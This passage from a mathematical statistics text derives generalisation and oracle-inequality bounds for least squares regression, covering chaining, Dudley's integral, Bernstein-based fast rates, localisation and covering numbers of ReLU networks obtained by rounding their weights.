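To make this precise, write S(g) = (1/n) Σ U_i g(z_i) for fixed points, and let D be the L2 distance between f and g on the sample. With a_i = f(z_i) − g(z_i), the expectation of exp(λU_i a_i/n) is cosh(λa_i/n), which is at most exp(λ²a_i²/(2n²)). Multiplying over the n independent signs gives

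E exp(λ(S(f) − S(g))) ≤ exp(λ²D²/(2n)) for every real λ.

Sarkar's *Uniform Law of Large Numbers* defines a sub-Gaussian process by a bound of this kind. The difference between any two random variables in such a process has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the distance between them in a given metric. Here that distance is D/√n, so |S(f) − S(g)| exceeds t with probability at most 2·exp(−nt²/(2D²)).

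Massart's lemma bounds the largest of finitely many such variables. Suppose a set contains N functions, each with L2 norm at most s on the sample. For λ > 0, the exponential of λ·max S(g) is at most the sum of the N exponentials exp(λS(g)), whose expectation is at most N·exp(λ²s²/(2n)). By Jensen's inequality, E max S(g) is then at most (log N)/λ + λs²/(2n), and the best choice of λ gives

E max S(g) ≤ s·√(2·log N / n).

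For the ten-cell class with 1,000 points, s = 1 and N = 1,024, so the bound is 0.118, compared with the actual value of 0.08.

Together, a cover and Massart's lemma bound the Rademacher complexity of an infinite class. For functions with values in [−1, 1] and an L1 cover at radius u,

R(G) ≤ u + √(2·log N_1(u)/n),

where N_1(u) is the largest covering number over all placements of the n points. This single-scale bound adds the approximation error of the cover to the largest signed average within it. A finer cover reduces u but increases log N_1(u).

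### Chaining and Dudley's integral

The single-scale bound is loose because a fine cover contains many functions that nearly coincide and so have nearly the same signed average. Massart's lemma counts them as N separate chances for a large signed average, each with the full length s. Chaining approximates each function by a sequence of elements from increasingly fine covers and applies Massart's lemma only to the steps between successive elements, which are more numerous but shorter at finer scales.

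Let c be an upper bound on the L2 norms of all functions in G on the sample, and let 0 < α < c/2. Dudley's entropy integral bounds the empirical Rademacher complexity by

4α + (12/√n) ∫ from α to c/2 of √(log N_2(u)) du.

According to Sonoda and colleagues, Dudley introduced entropy integrals in 1967 to study Gaussian processes. The proof for random signs is short, and Kakade gives it in full in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*.

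Set ε_j = c·2^(−j), and let T_j be a smallest L2 cover of G at radius ε_j. For j = 0 the zero function is enough. For each g in G, let g_j be a member of T_j within ε_j of g. Then, for any number of levels J,

g = (g − g_J) + (g_J − g_(J−1)) + ... + (g_1 − g_0), with g_0 = 0.

The remainder g − g_J has L2 norm at most ε_J, so it contributes at most ε_J to the signed average. At level j, the triangle inequality bounds the L2 norm of g_j − g_(j−1) by ε_j + ε_(j−1) = 3ε_j. There are at most |T_j|·|T_(j−1)| ≤ |T_j|² such differences, however many functions G contains, so by Massart's lemma the largest contributes at most

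3ε_j·√(4·log N_2(ε_j)/n) = 6ε_j·√(log N_2(ε_j)/n).

Since ε_j = 2(ε_j − ε_(j+1)), this equals 12·(ε_j − ε_(j+1))·√(log N_2(ε_j)/n). The covering number can only grow as the radius shrinks, so this is at most 12/√n times the integral of √(log N_2(u)) from ε_(j+1) to ε_j. Summing over the levels bounds the total by 12/√n times the same integral from ε_(J+1) to c/2. We take J to be the last level with ε_J ≥ 2α. If there is none, 4α exceeds c and the bound is trivial. Otherwise, ε_J is below 4α and ε_(J+1) is at least α, which gives the stated bound.

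For the squared losses of truncated networks, c = 4β², and the expected estimation error of least squares is at most

8α + (24/√n) ∫ from α to 2β² of √(log N_2(u/(4β), T_βF)) du,

where N_2 is the largest L2 covering number over all placements of the n inputs. The conventions differ between papers. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), for example, uses distances without the division by n, so its integral runs up to √n and has 12/n in front. Rescaling the radius turns one form into the other.

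The cutoff α is useful when covers at small radii are very large or have no known bound, and some cutoff term is then unavoidable. Alon and colleagues give the example of all 2^n functions with values ±α on the n points. The zero function covers this class at radius α, so covers at larger radii give no information about it. But for every sign pattern some function matches all the signs, so the complexity is exactly α. Their paper reduces the coefficient of α from 4 to 1, the best possible. In the usual proof, the covers are chosen separately, so the bound on the steps between levels stays at 2α or more as the radii approach α. Alon and colleagues choose the covers jointly so that successive approximations of the same function move closer together. For classes whose entropy grows slowly enough, such as parametric classes, α can go to zero and the coefficient has no effect.

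### One scale against many

Consider functions with values in [−1, 1] and entropy V·log(1/u) for u < 1, as in a parametric class with V parameters. At u = 1/√n the single-scale bound is

1/√n + √(V·log n/n).

Pollard's inequality has the same order. With B = 1, it becomes informative once ε exceeds roughly 8·√(V·log n/n). In the entropy integral, α can be zero, because √(log(1/u)) has a finite integral down to zero. From 0 to 1/2 the integral is about 0.63, so

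R(G) ≤ 7.5·√(V/n).

The chaining bound has no log n factor. At level j the entropy is V·j·log 2, so the level's contribution is proportional to 2^(−j)·√j, and the first three levels account for almost four fifths of the total. The single-scale bound combines the entropy of the finest level, about ½·V·log n, with the full length instead of the shorter length at that level. The exact value for the ten-cell class, about 0.8·√(V/n), has the same order as the chaining bound.

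However, chaining improves the bound only when n is very large. Since √(log n) is only 3.7 at n = 1,000,000, the single-scale bound is about half the chaining bound there, and it remains smaller until n exceeds 10^24. Removing the logarithm still matters in theory, where the aim is to find the correct dependence on n. For classes of functions with values 0 and 1, Alon and colleagues recount how the ghost-sample argument of Vapnik and Chervonenkis led to a sample size of order V·log(1/ε)/ε² for a deviation of ε. Here V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every pattern of values. Chaining, combined with better covers, reduced the sample size to order V/ε², which is optimal.

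For classes with larger entropy, chaining improves the power of n. Suppose the entropy is 1/u, the order for 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1]. The single-scale bound u + √(2/(un)) has its minimum, 2.4·n^(−1/3), at u = (2n)^(−1/3). The integral of u^(−1/2) from 0 to 1/2 is √2, so chaining gives 17/√n. At n = 1,000,000 the single-scale bound is 0.024 and the chaining bound is 0.017, and the ratio between them grows with n. Kakade's notes treat the similar case of non-decreasing functions with values in [−1, 1], whose entropy is of order (log n)/u. The single-scale bound is then of order (log n/n)^(1/3), and the chaining bound is of order √(log n/n).

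*Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* does the calculation for entropy u^(−p) with any p > 0. The table omits constants.

| Entropy at radius u | One scale | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| V·log(1/u) | √(V·log n/n) | √(V/n) |
| 1/u | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| u^(−2) | n^(−1/4) | (log n)·n^(−1/2) |
| u^(−p) with p > 2 | n^(−1/(p+2)) | n^(−1/p) |

When p ≥ 2, the integral diverges at zero, so the cutoff α is necessary. For p > 2, the best α is of order n^(−1/p), and it determines the rate.

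The rate n^(−1/p) is tight for Lipschitz functions on [0, 1]^d with d > 2, where p = d. Let X be uniform on the cube and let g(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample point, capped at 1. This function is 1-Lipschitz and its sample average is zero. The n balls of radius t around the sample points fill at most n·(2t)^d of the cube's volume, which is one half when t = ½(2n)^(−1/d). At least half the cube is then farther than t from every sample point, so the expectation of g exceeds its sample average by at least t/2. With d = 10 and a million points, t/2 is about 0.06.

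Chen and Jin (2020), in *Random Processes and Chaining*, compare Dudley's bound with Sudakov's lower bound, which holds when the random variables are jointly normal. Up to constants, Dudley's bound is the area under the graph of √(log N(u)), and Sudakov's is the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it. When the entropy log N(u) is V·log(1/u), the two areas are 0.89·√V and 0.43·√V. When it is 1/u, with u up to 1, they are 2 and 1. In both cases the entropy determines the expected supremum up to a constant factor.

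### The limit at 1/√n

Chaining cannot bring the bound below order 1/√n, because the uniform deviation itself is that large. If the loss of a single function has standard deviation σ, its sample average typically misses its expectation by about σ/√n. Two functions whose losses differ are enough to make the expected supremum at least of order 1/√n, because the mean of the larger deviation is half the mean absolute difference between the two deviations, which is of that order. Kohler points out that the bound in Pollard's inequality does not converge to zero for ε ≤ 1/√n.

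For least squares this can be far too pessimistic. In the earlier example, Y = X² ± ½ with X uniform on [0, 1], and the class consists of the functions aσ(x) + bσ(x − ½). The loss of the zero function is Y², which has a standard deviation of 0.52. With a million observations, its average typically differs from its expectation by about 0.0005. The estimation error of the least squares fit is about 2·¼/n = 0.0000005, a thousand times smaller.

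Under other losses, the error can actually be of order 1/√n. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) gives an example with absolute error, in which X is equally likely to be any of 2n perpendicular unit vectors and the response is +1/√n or −1/√n, with a fixed but unknown sign for each vector. A sample of n pairs reveals at most n of the 2n signs. On the other vectors, no method can guarantee an average absolute error below 1/√n, so the overall error can be as large as 1/(2√n). Under squared error, predicting zero on the vectors not in the sample adds at most 1/n to the error.

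Many published bounds for neural networks have the slower rate. In *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) compare three covering-number bounds for Transformers, including their own. All three are of order B/√n up to logarithmic factors, where B depends on the weights and the architecture. To reach order 1/n for the squared loss, a proof has to use the fact that the losses of f and m fluctuate almost together when f is close to m.

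## Getting an error of order 1/n instead of 1/√n

Proofs of the faster rate use the difference between the losses of f and m, which cancels the fluctuations that both losses share.

### The variance of the excess loss

The excess loss of a function f at a pair (x, y) is

g_f(x, y) = |f(x) − y|² − |m(x) − y|².

Its expectation is the L2 error of f. It also factors as

g_f(x, y) = (f(x) − m(x))·(f(x) + m(x) − 2y).

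If f(x), m(x) and y all lie in [−β, β], the second factor is at most 4β in absolute value. Squaring and taking expectations gives

Var g_f ≤ E g_f² ≤ 16β²·E g_f.

The variance of the excess loss is therefore at most 16β² times its mean. Averaging over Y first would lower the constant 16 to 16/3, but Kohler uses 16.

Suppose Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that m = 0, and let f be a positive constant c. Then g_f = c² − 2cY, which has mean c² and standard deviation 2c. With a million observations, the sample average of g_f typically differs from this mean by about 2c/1,000. For c = 0.1 that is 0.0002, or 2% of the mean of 0.01. For c = 0.01 it is 20% of the mean, and for c = 0.001 it is twice the mean. We cannot reliably distinguish this last function from m using the sample, but choosing it instead of m gives an L2 error of only 0.000001. With n observations, the typical deviation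 equals the mean when c² = 4/n, so the L2 error of a function that we cannot tell apart from m is of order 1/n.

### Bernstein's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the variables, so it cannot exploit a small variance. Bernstein's inequality can. If n independent variables have mean zero, variance at most v and values at most b, their average exceeds s with probability at most

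exp(−n·s² / (2v + 2bs/3)).

For deviations small compared with v/b, the first term of the denominator dominates, and a small variance makes the exponent large.

To use this, we compare the L2 error of f with twice the sample average of its excess loss. Let D be the L2 error of f. The statement

D − 2·(1/n) Σ g_f(X_i, Y_i) > t

is the same as

D − (1/n) Σ g_f(X_i, Y_i) > (t + D)/2.

The deviation that has to occur now grows with D, and so does the variance, which is at most 16β²D. Since D − g_f never exceeds 8β², Bernstein's inequality with s = (t + D)/2 has a denominator of at most 35β²(t + D). The numerator is n(t + D)²/4. One factor of t + D cancels, and the probability is at most

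exp(−nt/(139β²)).

The exponent is linear in t instead of quadratic. In the running example, with t = 0.001, the exponent is 7.2, so the probability is below one in a thousand. Hoeffding's inequality for a deviation of 0.001 in the loss has an exponent of 0.125, so its bound gives no information.

For N functions fixed in advance, a union bound multiplies the probability by N. Integrating over t then shows that the largest value of D − 2·(1/n) Σ g_f among them is on average at most

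139β²·(log N + 1)/n.

The factor of 2 in front of the sample average makes it possible to reduce the error from √(log N/n) to log N/n, because it leaves a margin of D/2 that grows with the distance from m.

Extending the bound to an infinite class with a finite sup norm cover takes one more step. If f lies within δ of a cover member h with values in [−β, β], their excess losses differ by at most 4βδ at every point. Replacing f by h therefore changes the expectation by at most 4βδ and twice the sample average by at most 8βδ, which adds 12βδ to the bound.

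### The inequality of Lee, Bartlett and Williamson

The 1996 inequality of Lee, Bartlett and Williamson achieves the same with L1 covers on the sample points. Let F be a class of functions with values in [−β, β], and let |Y| ≤ β with β ≥ 1. For all a, b > 0 and 0 < ε ≤ 1/2, the probability that some f in F satisfies

E g_f − (1/n) Σ g_f(X_i, Y_i) > ε·(a + b + E g_f)

is at most

14 · sup N_1(bε/(20β), F, x_1..x_n) · exp(−ε²(1 − ε)·a·n / (214(1 + ε)β⁴)),

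where the supremum runs over all placements of the n points. The number b sets the radius of the cover and a sets the exponent.

Kohler's proof follows the same outline as the proof of Pollard's inequality, but the variance bound changes each step. In the ghost sample step, the variance is at most 16β²·E g_f, and the squared threshold in Chebyshev's inequality also grows with E g_f. The ghost average is therefore close to its expectation with probability at least 7/8 when n exceeds 128β²/(ε²(a + b)). The theorem is trivial for smaller n.

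After symmetrisation, the threshold still contains the expectation E g_f, which must be replaced because a cover on the sample points does not control expectations. The variance bound gives E g_f ≥ E g_f²/(16β²), and the proof then replaces E g_f² with the sample average of g_f². This step requires a second probability bound for the gap between that average and E g_f².

Once the sample points are fixed, only the signs U_i are random. For a member g of the cover, let v be the average of g² over the sample points, which is also the average variance of the signed terms U_i g(z_i). The threshold has the form A_1 + A_2·v, where A_1 is about εa/4 and A_2 = ε(1 − ε)/(64β²(1 + ε)). A function with a larger variance therefore fluctuates more but also has a higher threshold. If we ignore the range term, Bernstein's exponent is n(A_1 + A_2·v)²/(2v). It is smallest at v = A_1/A_2, where it equals 2nA_1A_2,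 or ε²(1 − ε)an/(128(1 + ε)β²). With the range term included, Kohler gets 140 in place of 128.

The exponent in the theorem contains β⁴ because the second probability bound concerns g_f², which can be as large as 16β⁴. Dividing the responses and the functions by β, applying the theorem with a bound of 1, and multiplying the resulting L2 error by β² gives the same result with β² in place of β⁴.

### The oracle inequality

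An oracle inequality bounds the L2 error of an estimate by a multiple of the approximation error plus a complexity term. The name refers to an imaginary oracle who knows m and can pick the best function in the class. For the truncated least squares estimate m_n, Kohler proves

E ∫ |m_n(x) − m(x)|² P_X(dx) ≤ c·β⁴·(1 + sup log N_1(1/(80βn), T_βF, x_1..x_n))/n + 2·inf over f in F of ∫ |f(x) − m(x)|² P_X(dx).

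The proof splits the L2 error into T_1 + T_2, where T_2 is twice the sample average of the excess loss of m_n. Least squares minimizes the training loss over F, and truncation cannot raise that loss, so T_2 is at most twice the sample average of the excess loss of any fixed f in F. The expectation of T_2 is therefore at most twice the approximation error.

If T_1 exceeds t, some f in T_βF satisfies

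E g_f − (1/n) Σ g_f(X_i, Y_i) > ½·(t/2 + t/2 + E g_f),

which is the event in the theorem of Lee, Bartlett and Williamson with ε = 1/2 and a = b = t/2. The cover then has radius t/(80β). For t ≥ 1/n this is at least 1/(80βn), so one covering number N, taken at the smallest radius, serves for all such t. The exponent is nt divided by 16·214·1.5·β⁴ = 5,136β⁴, and

P{T_1 > t} ≤ 14·N·exp(−nt/(5,136β⁴)).

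The expectation of T_1 is at most δ plus the integral of this bound from δ to infinity. With δ = 5,136β⁴·log N/n, the factor N cancels and the integral is 14·5,136β⁴/n. The complexity term is therefore

5,136β⁴·(log N + 14)/n.

Setting δ = 5,136β⁴·log(14N)/n instead reduces the 14 to 3.6.

The small radius adds little to the bound for a parametric class, whose entropy grows only logarithmically as the radius shrinks. The functions min(1, wx) have L1 covers of about 40n members at radius 1/(80n), so for a million observations log N is 17.5 and the complexity term is 0.16. Pollard's inequality, applied to the squared losses, bounds the expected estimation error by about 0.13, which is slightly better. With a hundred million observations, the oracle inequality gives 0.0019 and Pollard's gives 0.014. Even for a class with one parameter, the oracle inequality improves on Pollard's only beyond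 a million observations, because its constant is so large.

Most of the constant comes from symmetrisation. The direct argument with a sup norm cover of N members at radius δ gives

E(L2 error) ≤ 139β²·(log N + 1)/n + 12βδ + 2·(approximation error),

with a constant 37 times smaller.

### The price of the factor 2

The oracle inequality doubles the approximation error, while the uniform deviation bound leaves it unchanged. Getting a complexity term of order 1/n requires some factor greater than one on the approximation error.

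Let Y be +1 with probability (1 + h)/2 and −1 otherwise, so that m = h, and let the class contain only the constants 1 and −1. Their L2 errors are (1 − h)² and (1 + h)², which differ by 4h. Least squares picks the constant that matches the majority of the responses. For h = 1/√n and large n, the majority is −1 with probability about 0.16, so the expected error of least squares exceeds that of the better constant by about 0.63/√n. Therefore no inequality that counts the approximation error once and has a remainder of order 1/n can hold for this class.

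Counting the approximation error twice removes the difficulty, because the approximation error here is close to 1 and the extra copy easily exceeds 0.63/√n. The factor of 2 is harmless when the class contains functions close to m, as it does when theorists let the network grow with n to obtain convergence rates. It matters when the class contains no function close to m, because a bound of twice a large error is not very informative.

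### Localisation

The oracle inequality uses one covering number at one radius, which works well for parametric classes and badly for large ones. For the 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], the entropy at radius 1/(80n) is of order n, so the bound is vacuous. The version with sup norm covers lets us choose the radius. With β = 1 and entropy at most 1/δ, it gives

12δ + 139·(1 + 1/δ)/n,

which is smallest at δ = 3.4/√n and is then about 82/√n. The slow rate has returned, because the replacement of f by a cover member costs an amount proportional to δ rather than δ².

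Localisation avoids this loss by chaining only over functions near m. Take the sample points as fixed, let Y_i = m(x_i) + ξ_i with independent normal noise of variance σ², and suppose that m belongs to the class. Let D now be the L2 distance on the sample between the least squares fit and m. The training loss of the fit is no larger than that of m, and expanding the squares gives

D² ≤ (2/n) Σ ξ_i·(m_n(x_i) − m(x_i)).

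The right-hand side measures how well the fit correlates with the noise, and it is at most its supremum over the whole class. Normal noise has the same sub-Gaussian increments as random signs, multiplied by σ, so Dudley's integral for the Lipschitz functions, with α = 0, bounds the expected D² by 34σ/√n.

But if the fit is within r of m, only the functions within r of m matter. Chaining over that ball starts from the radius r instead of 1, so the expected supremum is at most

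ψ(r) = (12σ/√n) ∫ from 0 to r/2 of √(log N_2(u)) du.

A fit at distance r from m has to correlate with the noise by at least r²/2, while the ball of radius r typically allows no more than ψ(r). As r grows, r² increases faster than ψ(r). Beyond the solution of

r² = 2ψ(r)

the noise is therefore too weak to pull the fit that far away. This argument treats the supremum as if it equalled its expectation. Its fluctuations are of order σr/√n, so a full proof, which adds up the probabilities over balls of radius r, 2r, 4r and so on, bounds the expected D² by a constant times r².

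For the Lipschitz functions, the integral of u^(−1/2) from 0 to r/2 is √(2r). The equation becomes r² = 24σ·√(2r/n), and its solution satisfies

r² = 110·σ^(4/3)·n^(−2/3).

At n = 1,000,000 and σ = ½, this bound is 0.0044, compared with 0.017 from chaining over the whole class. It holds at the sample points. The same variance argument extends it to new inputs, since |f − m|² lies between 0 and 4β² and so its variance is at most 4β² times its mean.

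The rate n^(−2/3) is the best possible for Lipschitz functions on [0, 1]. Ou and Bölcskei explain this with a theorem of Yang and Barron, which applies to normal noise and bounded regression functions under a mild condition on the packing numbers. Let M(κ) be the packing number, in L2(P_X) distance, of the set of possible regression functions. The theorem says that the minimax rate is κ², where κ solves

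κ² = log M(κ)/n.

For Lipschitz functions log M(κ) is of order 1/κ, so κ³ is of order 1/n and κ² of order n^(−2/3).

A finite class reaches the same rate without chaining. Suppose least squares searches only the members of a sup norm cover of the Lipschitz functions at radius ε. The approximation error is at most ε², nothing needs replacing, and the direct argument above with β = 1 gives

2ε² + 139·(1 + 1/ε)/n.

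The best ε is about 3.3·n^(−1/3). With a million observations, the bound is 0.0065, compared with 0.082 when the same inequality is applied to the whole class. Theorists also use neural networks as a smaller class that comes close to every possible m.

Localisation also removes the logarithm for parametric classes. In a linear class with V coefficients, a ball of radius r has entropy at most V·log(3r/u) at radius u. The entropy integral is about 0.82·r√V, and solving for r gives r² of about 390σ²V/n. The exact expected error on the sample is σ²V/n, so the bound has the right dependence on σ, V and n but is about 390 times too large.

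When the entropy is of order u^(−p) with p > 2, localisation does not improve the chaining rate of n^(−1/p), because the cutoff α still determines it. A finite cover of suitable radius gives the faster rate n^(−2/(2+p)). For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, p = 10, so chaining gives n^(−0.1) and the finite cover gives about n^(−0.167).

### Normal noise

The theorem of Lee, Bartlett and Williamson requires bounded responses, which rules out normal noise. Two oracle inequalities for normal noise use sup norm covers instead.

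Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, considers noise of variance 1 and assumes that m and all functions in the class take values in [0, β], with β ≥ 1. Let N ≥ 3 be the sup norm covering number at radius δ, let A be the approximation error, and let Δ be the expected amount by which the training loss of the estimate exceeds the smallest training loss in the class. For all δ and η in (0, 1], the expected L2 error is at most

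(1 + η)²·[A + β²·(18·log N + 72)/(nη) + 32δβ + Δ].

The parameter η controls the factor that multiplies the approximation error A. This factor can be as close to 1 as we like, but the complexity term then grows like 1/η. Even the best choice of η adds a term of order √(A·log N/n). In the example with two constants, A is close to 1, and the excess of 0.63/√n has this form.

Ou and Bölcskei build on Schmidt-Hieber's techniques and give a proof with explicit constants. They first bound the error at the sample points, using localisation with a single scale, and then extend the bound to new inputs. Only the first step involves the noise. For a fixed cover member h, the correlation of the noise with h − m, divided by the length of h − m, is a standard normal variable whatever that length is. The expected maximum of the squares of N such variables is of order log N. The noise term in the inequality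 for D² is therefore at most of order D·σ·√(log N/n), apart from terms for the radius of the cover. D appears on both sides, and solving the quadratic inequality gives a D² of order σ²·log N/n.

The noise plays no role in the second step. Ou and Bölcskei show that, for N sequences of n independent variables with values in [0, 1], the largest amount by which a mean exceeds twice the corresponding sample average is at most 8·log_2 N/n in expectation. The usual bound for a maximum, which compares each mean with the sample average itself, is of order √(log N/n). They point out that this improvement is essential for the error to go to zero at a fast rate.

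Their final bound is

16·(A + Δ) + 64·(σ + δ)·δ + 800·(σ + σ² + β²)·(log_2 N + 1)/n,

for δ < 1/2, where Δ is now a bound on the gap in training loss that holds for every sample. The table compares the constants for β = 1 and, where the noise is normal, σ = 1. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out the terms that do not involve A or log N.

| Inequality | Response | Cover | Factor on A | Factor on log N/n |
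|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler | bounded | L1 on the sample, radius 1/(80n) | 2 | 5,136 |
| Bernstein and union bound | bounded | sup norm, any radius | 2 | 139 |
| Schmidt-Hieber, η = 0.41 | normal noise | sup norm, any radius | 2 | 87 |
| Ou and Bölcskei | normal noise | sup norm, any radius | 16 | 3,462 |

The rates are the same, but the constants differ by a factor of up to 59. The bound with the smaller constant is not always smaller, because the sup norm covering number can be much larger than the L1 covering number on the sample, or infinite.

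### Heavy-tailed responses

Kohler notes that his oracle inequality, like the earlier result of Kohler and Langer, also holds for unbounded responses with light tails.

Without such a condition the bound can fail even for a small class. Let m be zero and divide [0, 1] into N cells with s = n/N sample points each. The class contains the zero function and, for each cell, the function that is 1 on that cell and 0 elsewhere. The function for a given cell has a smaller sum of squared residuals than the zero function if the responses in that cell add up to more than s/2. Selecting it gives a squared L2 error of 1/N = s/n. With normal noise, the responses in some cell add up to more than s/2 only if s is at most of order log N, so the error is of order log N/n, which matches the oracle inequality.

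Suppose instead that |Y| exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, and that the sign of Y is random. The variance is finite, but the largest of n responses is of order n^(1/3). A single such response can push a cell over the threshold when s is also of order n^(1/3). The L2 error is then of order n^(−2/3), although log N is still of order log n.

### Training that stops short of the minimum

The oracle inequalities assume that the estimate minimises the training loss, exactly or nearly. In Kohler's proof, only the bound on T_2 uses this assumption, so if the training loss of the estimate is Δ above the minimum, the final bound increases by 2Δ. The rate does not change if Δ is of order log N/n.

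A larger gap does. Schmidt-Hieber also proves a lower bound, under which the expected L2 error is at least

(1 − η)²·Δ − β²·(18·log N + 76)/(nη) − 38δβ.

If an estimate from the class has a training loss far above the minimum, its L2 error is therefore large, whichever algorithm produced it. The subtracted terms are necessary. An estimate equal to m would have an L2 error of zero, but in a linear class with V coefficients its training loss would exceed the minimum by σ²V/n on average, because least squares also fits the noise.

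When log N is small compared with n, the two bounds together reduce the question of how well a training method estimates m to the size of Δ. For gradient descent, Δ is mostly unknown. Schmidt-Hieber mentions a heuristic argument by Choromanska and colleagues, based on an analogy with spin glasses in physics, that the training losses of local minima lie in a narrow band above the global minimum. A proof of this would bound Δ by the width of the band for every method that converges to a local minimum.

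### Other loss functions

The relation between variance and mean comes from the shape of the squared loss and fails for absolute error. In the biased coin example, where Y = +1 with probability (1 + h)/2, the best constant prediction under absolute error is 1, and predicting −1 increases the expected error by 2h. The difference between the two losses is 2Y, whose variance is close to 4 however small h is. At h = 1/√n, the wrong constant has the smaller error on the sample with probability 0.16, which adds 0.32/√n to the expected error.

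Under squared error, the best prediction is h. Even a method that gets the sign of h wrong and predicts −h has a squared L2 error of only 4h², which is 4/n when h = 1/√n.

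## Covering a network class by rounding its weights

To apply an oracle inequality to neural networks, we need the covering number of the network class. If all weights lie in [−B, B], we can bound this number from above by rounding. We round every weight toward zero to a fine grid, show that this hardly changes the function, and count the networks with weights on the grid. Ou and Bölcskei carry out this argument with explicit constants.

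### How a change in the weights spreads

In the running example, suppose one weight in the first hidden layer changes by h. Its unit then changes by at most h, because no input exceeds 1 and the ReLU function never enlarges a difference. Each of the 50 units in the second layer changes by at most h, each unit in the third by at most 50h, and the output by at most 2,500h.

In general, every weight may change by up to h at once. Assume B ≥ 1 and d ≤ r, and count the constants as weights. Number the layers from 0 (the inputs) to L + 1 (the output). Let M_l be the largest absolute value that any unit in layer l can take, and D_l the largest absolute difference between the values of the same unit in the two networks, over all units in that layer. For the inputs, M_0 ≤ 1 and D_0 = 0.

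A unit in layer l adds up at most r products of a weight and an incoming value, plus a constant. Its value is therefore at most B(r·M_(l−1) + 1), and applying this layer by layer gives

M_l ≤ (B(r+1))^l.

For the difference, let w and a be a weight and its incoming value in one network, and w' and a' their counterparts in the other. Then

w'a' − wa = w'(a' − a) + (w' − w)a.

The first term is at most B·D_(l−1) and the second at most h·M_(l−1). Adding up r such products and the change in the constant gives

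D_l ≤ rB·D_(l−1) + h(r·M_(l−1) + 1) ≤ rB·D_(l−1) + h(r+1)^l·B^(l−1).

By induction, D_l ≤ l·h·(r+1)^l·B^(l−1). This is true for l = 0. If it is true for layer l − 1, then the term rB·D_(l−1) is at most (l−1)·h·(r+1)^l·B^(l−1), and the other term adds one more copy of h(r+1)^l·B^(l−1). For the output layer, l = L + 1, so changing every weight by at most h changes the output at any input by at most

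h·(L+1)(r+1)^(L+1)·B^L.

In the running example, the factor in front of h is 4·51^4, or about 27 million. The recursion with the actual layer sizes gives 5.5 million, and each of the four sets of weights, from the first hidden layer to the output, contributes about 1.38 million. The contributions are similar because an error in an early weight grows as it passes through the later layers, and an error in a late weight multiplies a value that the earlier layers have already made large. The factor L + 1 therefore counts the sets of weights.

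Some networks do amplify errors this much. If all 5,700 weights equal 1, the output at the input (1, ..., 1) is 1,377,550, and lowering every weight by a small h lowers it by about 5.5 million times h. Truncation does not remove the effect. If half the output weights are close to 1 and the other half close to −1, the large values cancel to give an output near zero, but suitable changes of size h to the weights of the last two layers still move it by about 2.8 million times h.

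Sigmoid units take values between 0 and 1, so the rounding errors grow from layer to layer but the values do not. Langer (2018), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network*, therefore rounds each layer's weights on their own grid, coarse near the output and fine near the input. This roughly halves the amplification term in the entropy. For ReLU networks, separate grids would save almost nothing because the layers contribute nearly equally.

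### The grid cover

Now round every weight toward zero to a multiple of a spacing h. No weight moves by more than h, so the rounded network is within ε of the original everywhere on [0, 1]^d if

h = ε/((L+1)(r+1)^(L+1)·B^L).

The interval [−B, B] contains at most 2B/h + 1 grid values. With W weights, the rounded networks number at most (2B/h + 1)^W, and the entropy is at most

W·log(2(L+1)(r+1)^(L+1)·B^(L+1)/ε + 1).

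Since W is of order r²L, the entropy is of order

r²L·log((r+1)^L·B^L/ε).

This is a sup norm cover, so it works for every sample and in all three sample distances. It also covers the truncated networks, because truncation never moves two outputs further apart.

The number of weights is proportional to the depth L, and L is also the exponent of the amplification factor inside the logarithm. The entropy is therefore a sum of two terms, one of order r²L²·log(rB) and one of order r²L·log(1/ε), and the first dominates in deep networks. The width r affects the bound mainly through the number of weights, which grows as r², and its effect on the amplification adds only a logarithmic factor.

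Kohler's oracle inequality requires a cover of radius 1/(80n), which is 1.25·10^(−8) for a million observations. A spacing of 2^(−51) is fine enough, because 27 million times 2^(−51) is 1.20·10^(−8). Just under 2^52 multiples of 2^(−51) lie strictly between −1 and 1, so each weight takes 52 bits. About 25 of these bits offset the amplification, 26 provide the accuracy of 1/(80n), and one records the sign. Storing all 5,700 rounded weights of a network in the class therefore takes about 296,000 bits (37 kilobytes), or 205,000 nats.

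The same calculation for other architectures, with B = 1 and the radius unchanged, shows how depth and width differ:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Weights | Bits per weight | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 5,700 | 52 | 205,000 |
| 6 | 50 | 13,350 | 70 | 648,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 21,400 | 56 | 831,000 |
| 30 | 50 | 74,550 | 209 | 10,800,000 |

Making the network ten times deeper multiplies the number of weights by 13 but the entropy by 53. Doubling the width adds only four bits per weight, so nearly all of the increase in entropy comes from the larger number of weights.

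The other quantities affect the entropy less. A thousand times as much data requires a radius a thousand times smaller, which adds ten bits per weight. Allowing weights in [−10, 10] instead of [−1, 1] adds about 13 bits per weight and raises the entropy by a quarter. Langer lets the bound on the weights grow like a power of n, and at fixed depth the entropy is still only of order (r+1)²·(1 + log n + log r).

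A more careful perturbation bound would help little at this depth. Reducing the factor from 27 million to 5.5 million lowers the entropy by about 4%. Even if the network did not amplify rounding errors at all, each weight would need 28 bits, and the entropy would still be about 111,000 nats. At 30 hidden layers, however, amplification accounts for most of the 209 bits.

General formulas in the literature are much looser than this direct count. In the notation used here, Ou and Bölcskei's upper bound is 30·r²(L+1)·log_2((r+1)^(L+1)·B^(L+1)/ε) bits. For the running example this is 14.7 million bits, 50 times the direct count, because the formula uses 50,000 weights instead of 5,700 and 294 bits per weight instead of 52. The formula is simpler, also covers all smaller networks, and is sufficient when only the order of growth matters.

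### Sparse networks

Many theorems about neural network regression concern sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. A cover of such a class has to account for the positions of the non-zero weights as well as their values. Schmidt-Hieber does this for networks with at most s non-zero weights, all in [−1, 1]. Let

V = 2(d+1)(r+1)^L,

the product over all layers, including input and output, of the number of units plus one. A change of h in every weight changes the output by at most h·(L+1)V.

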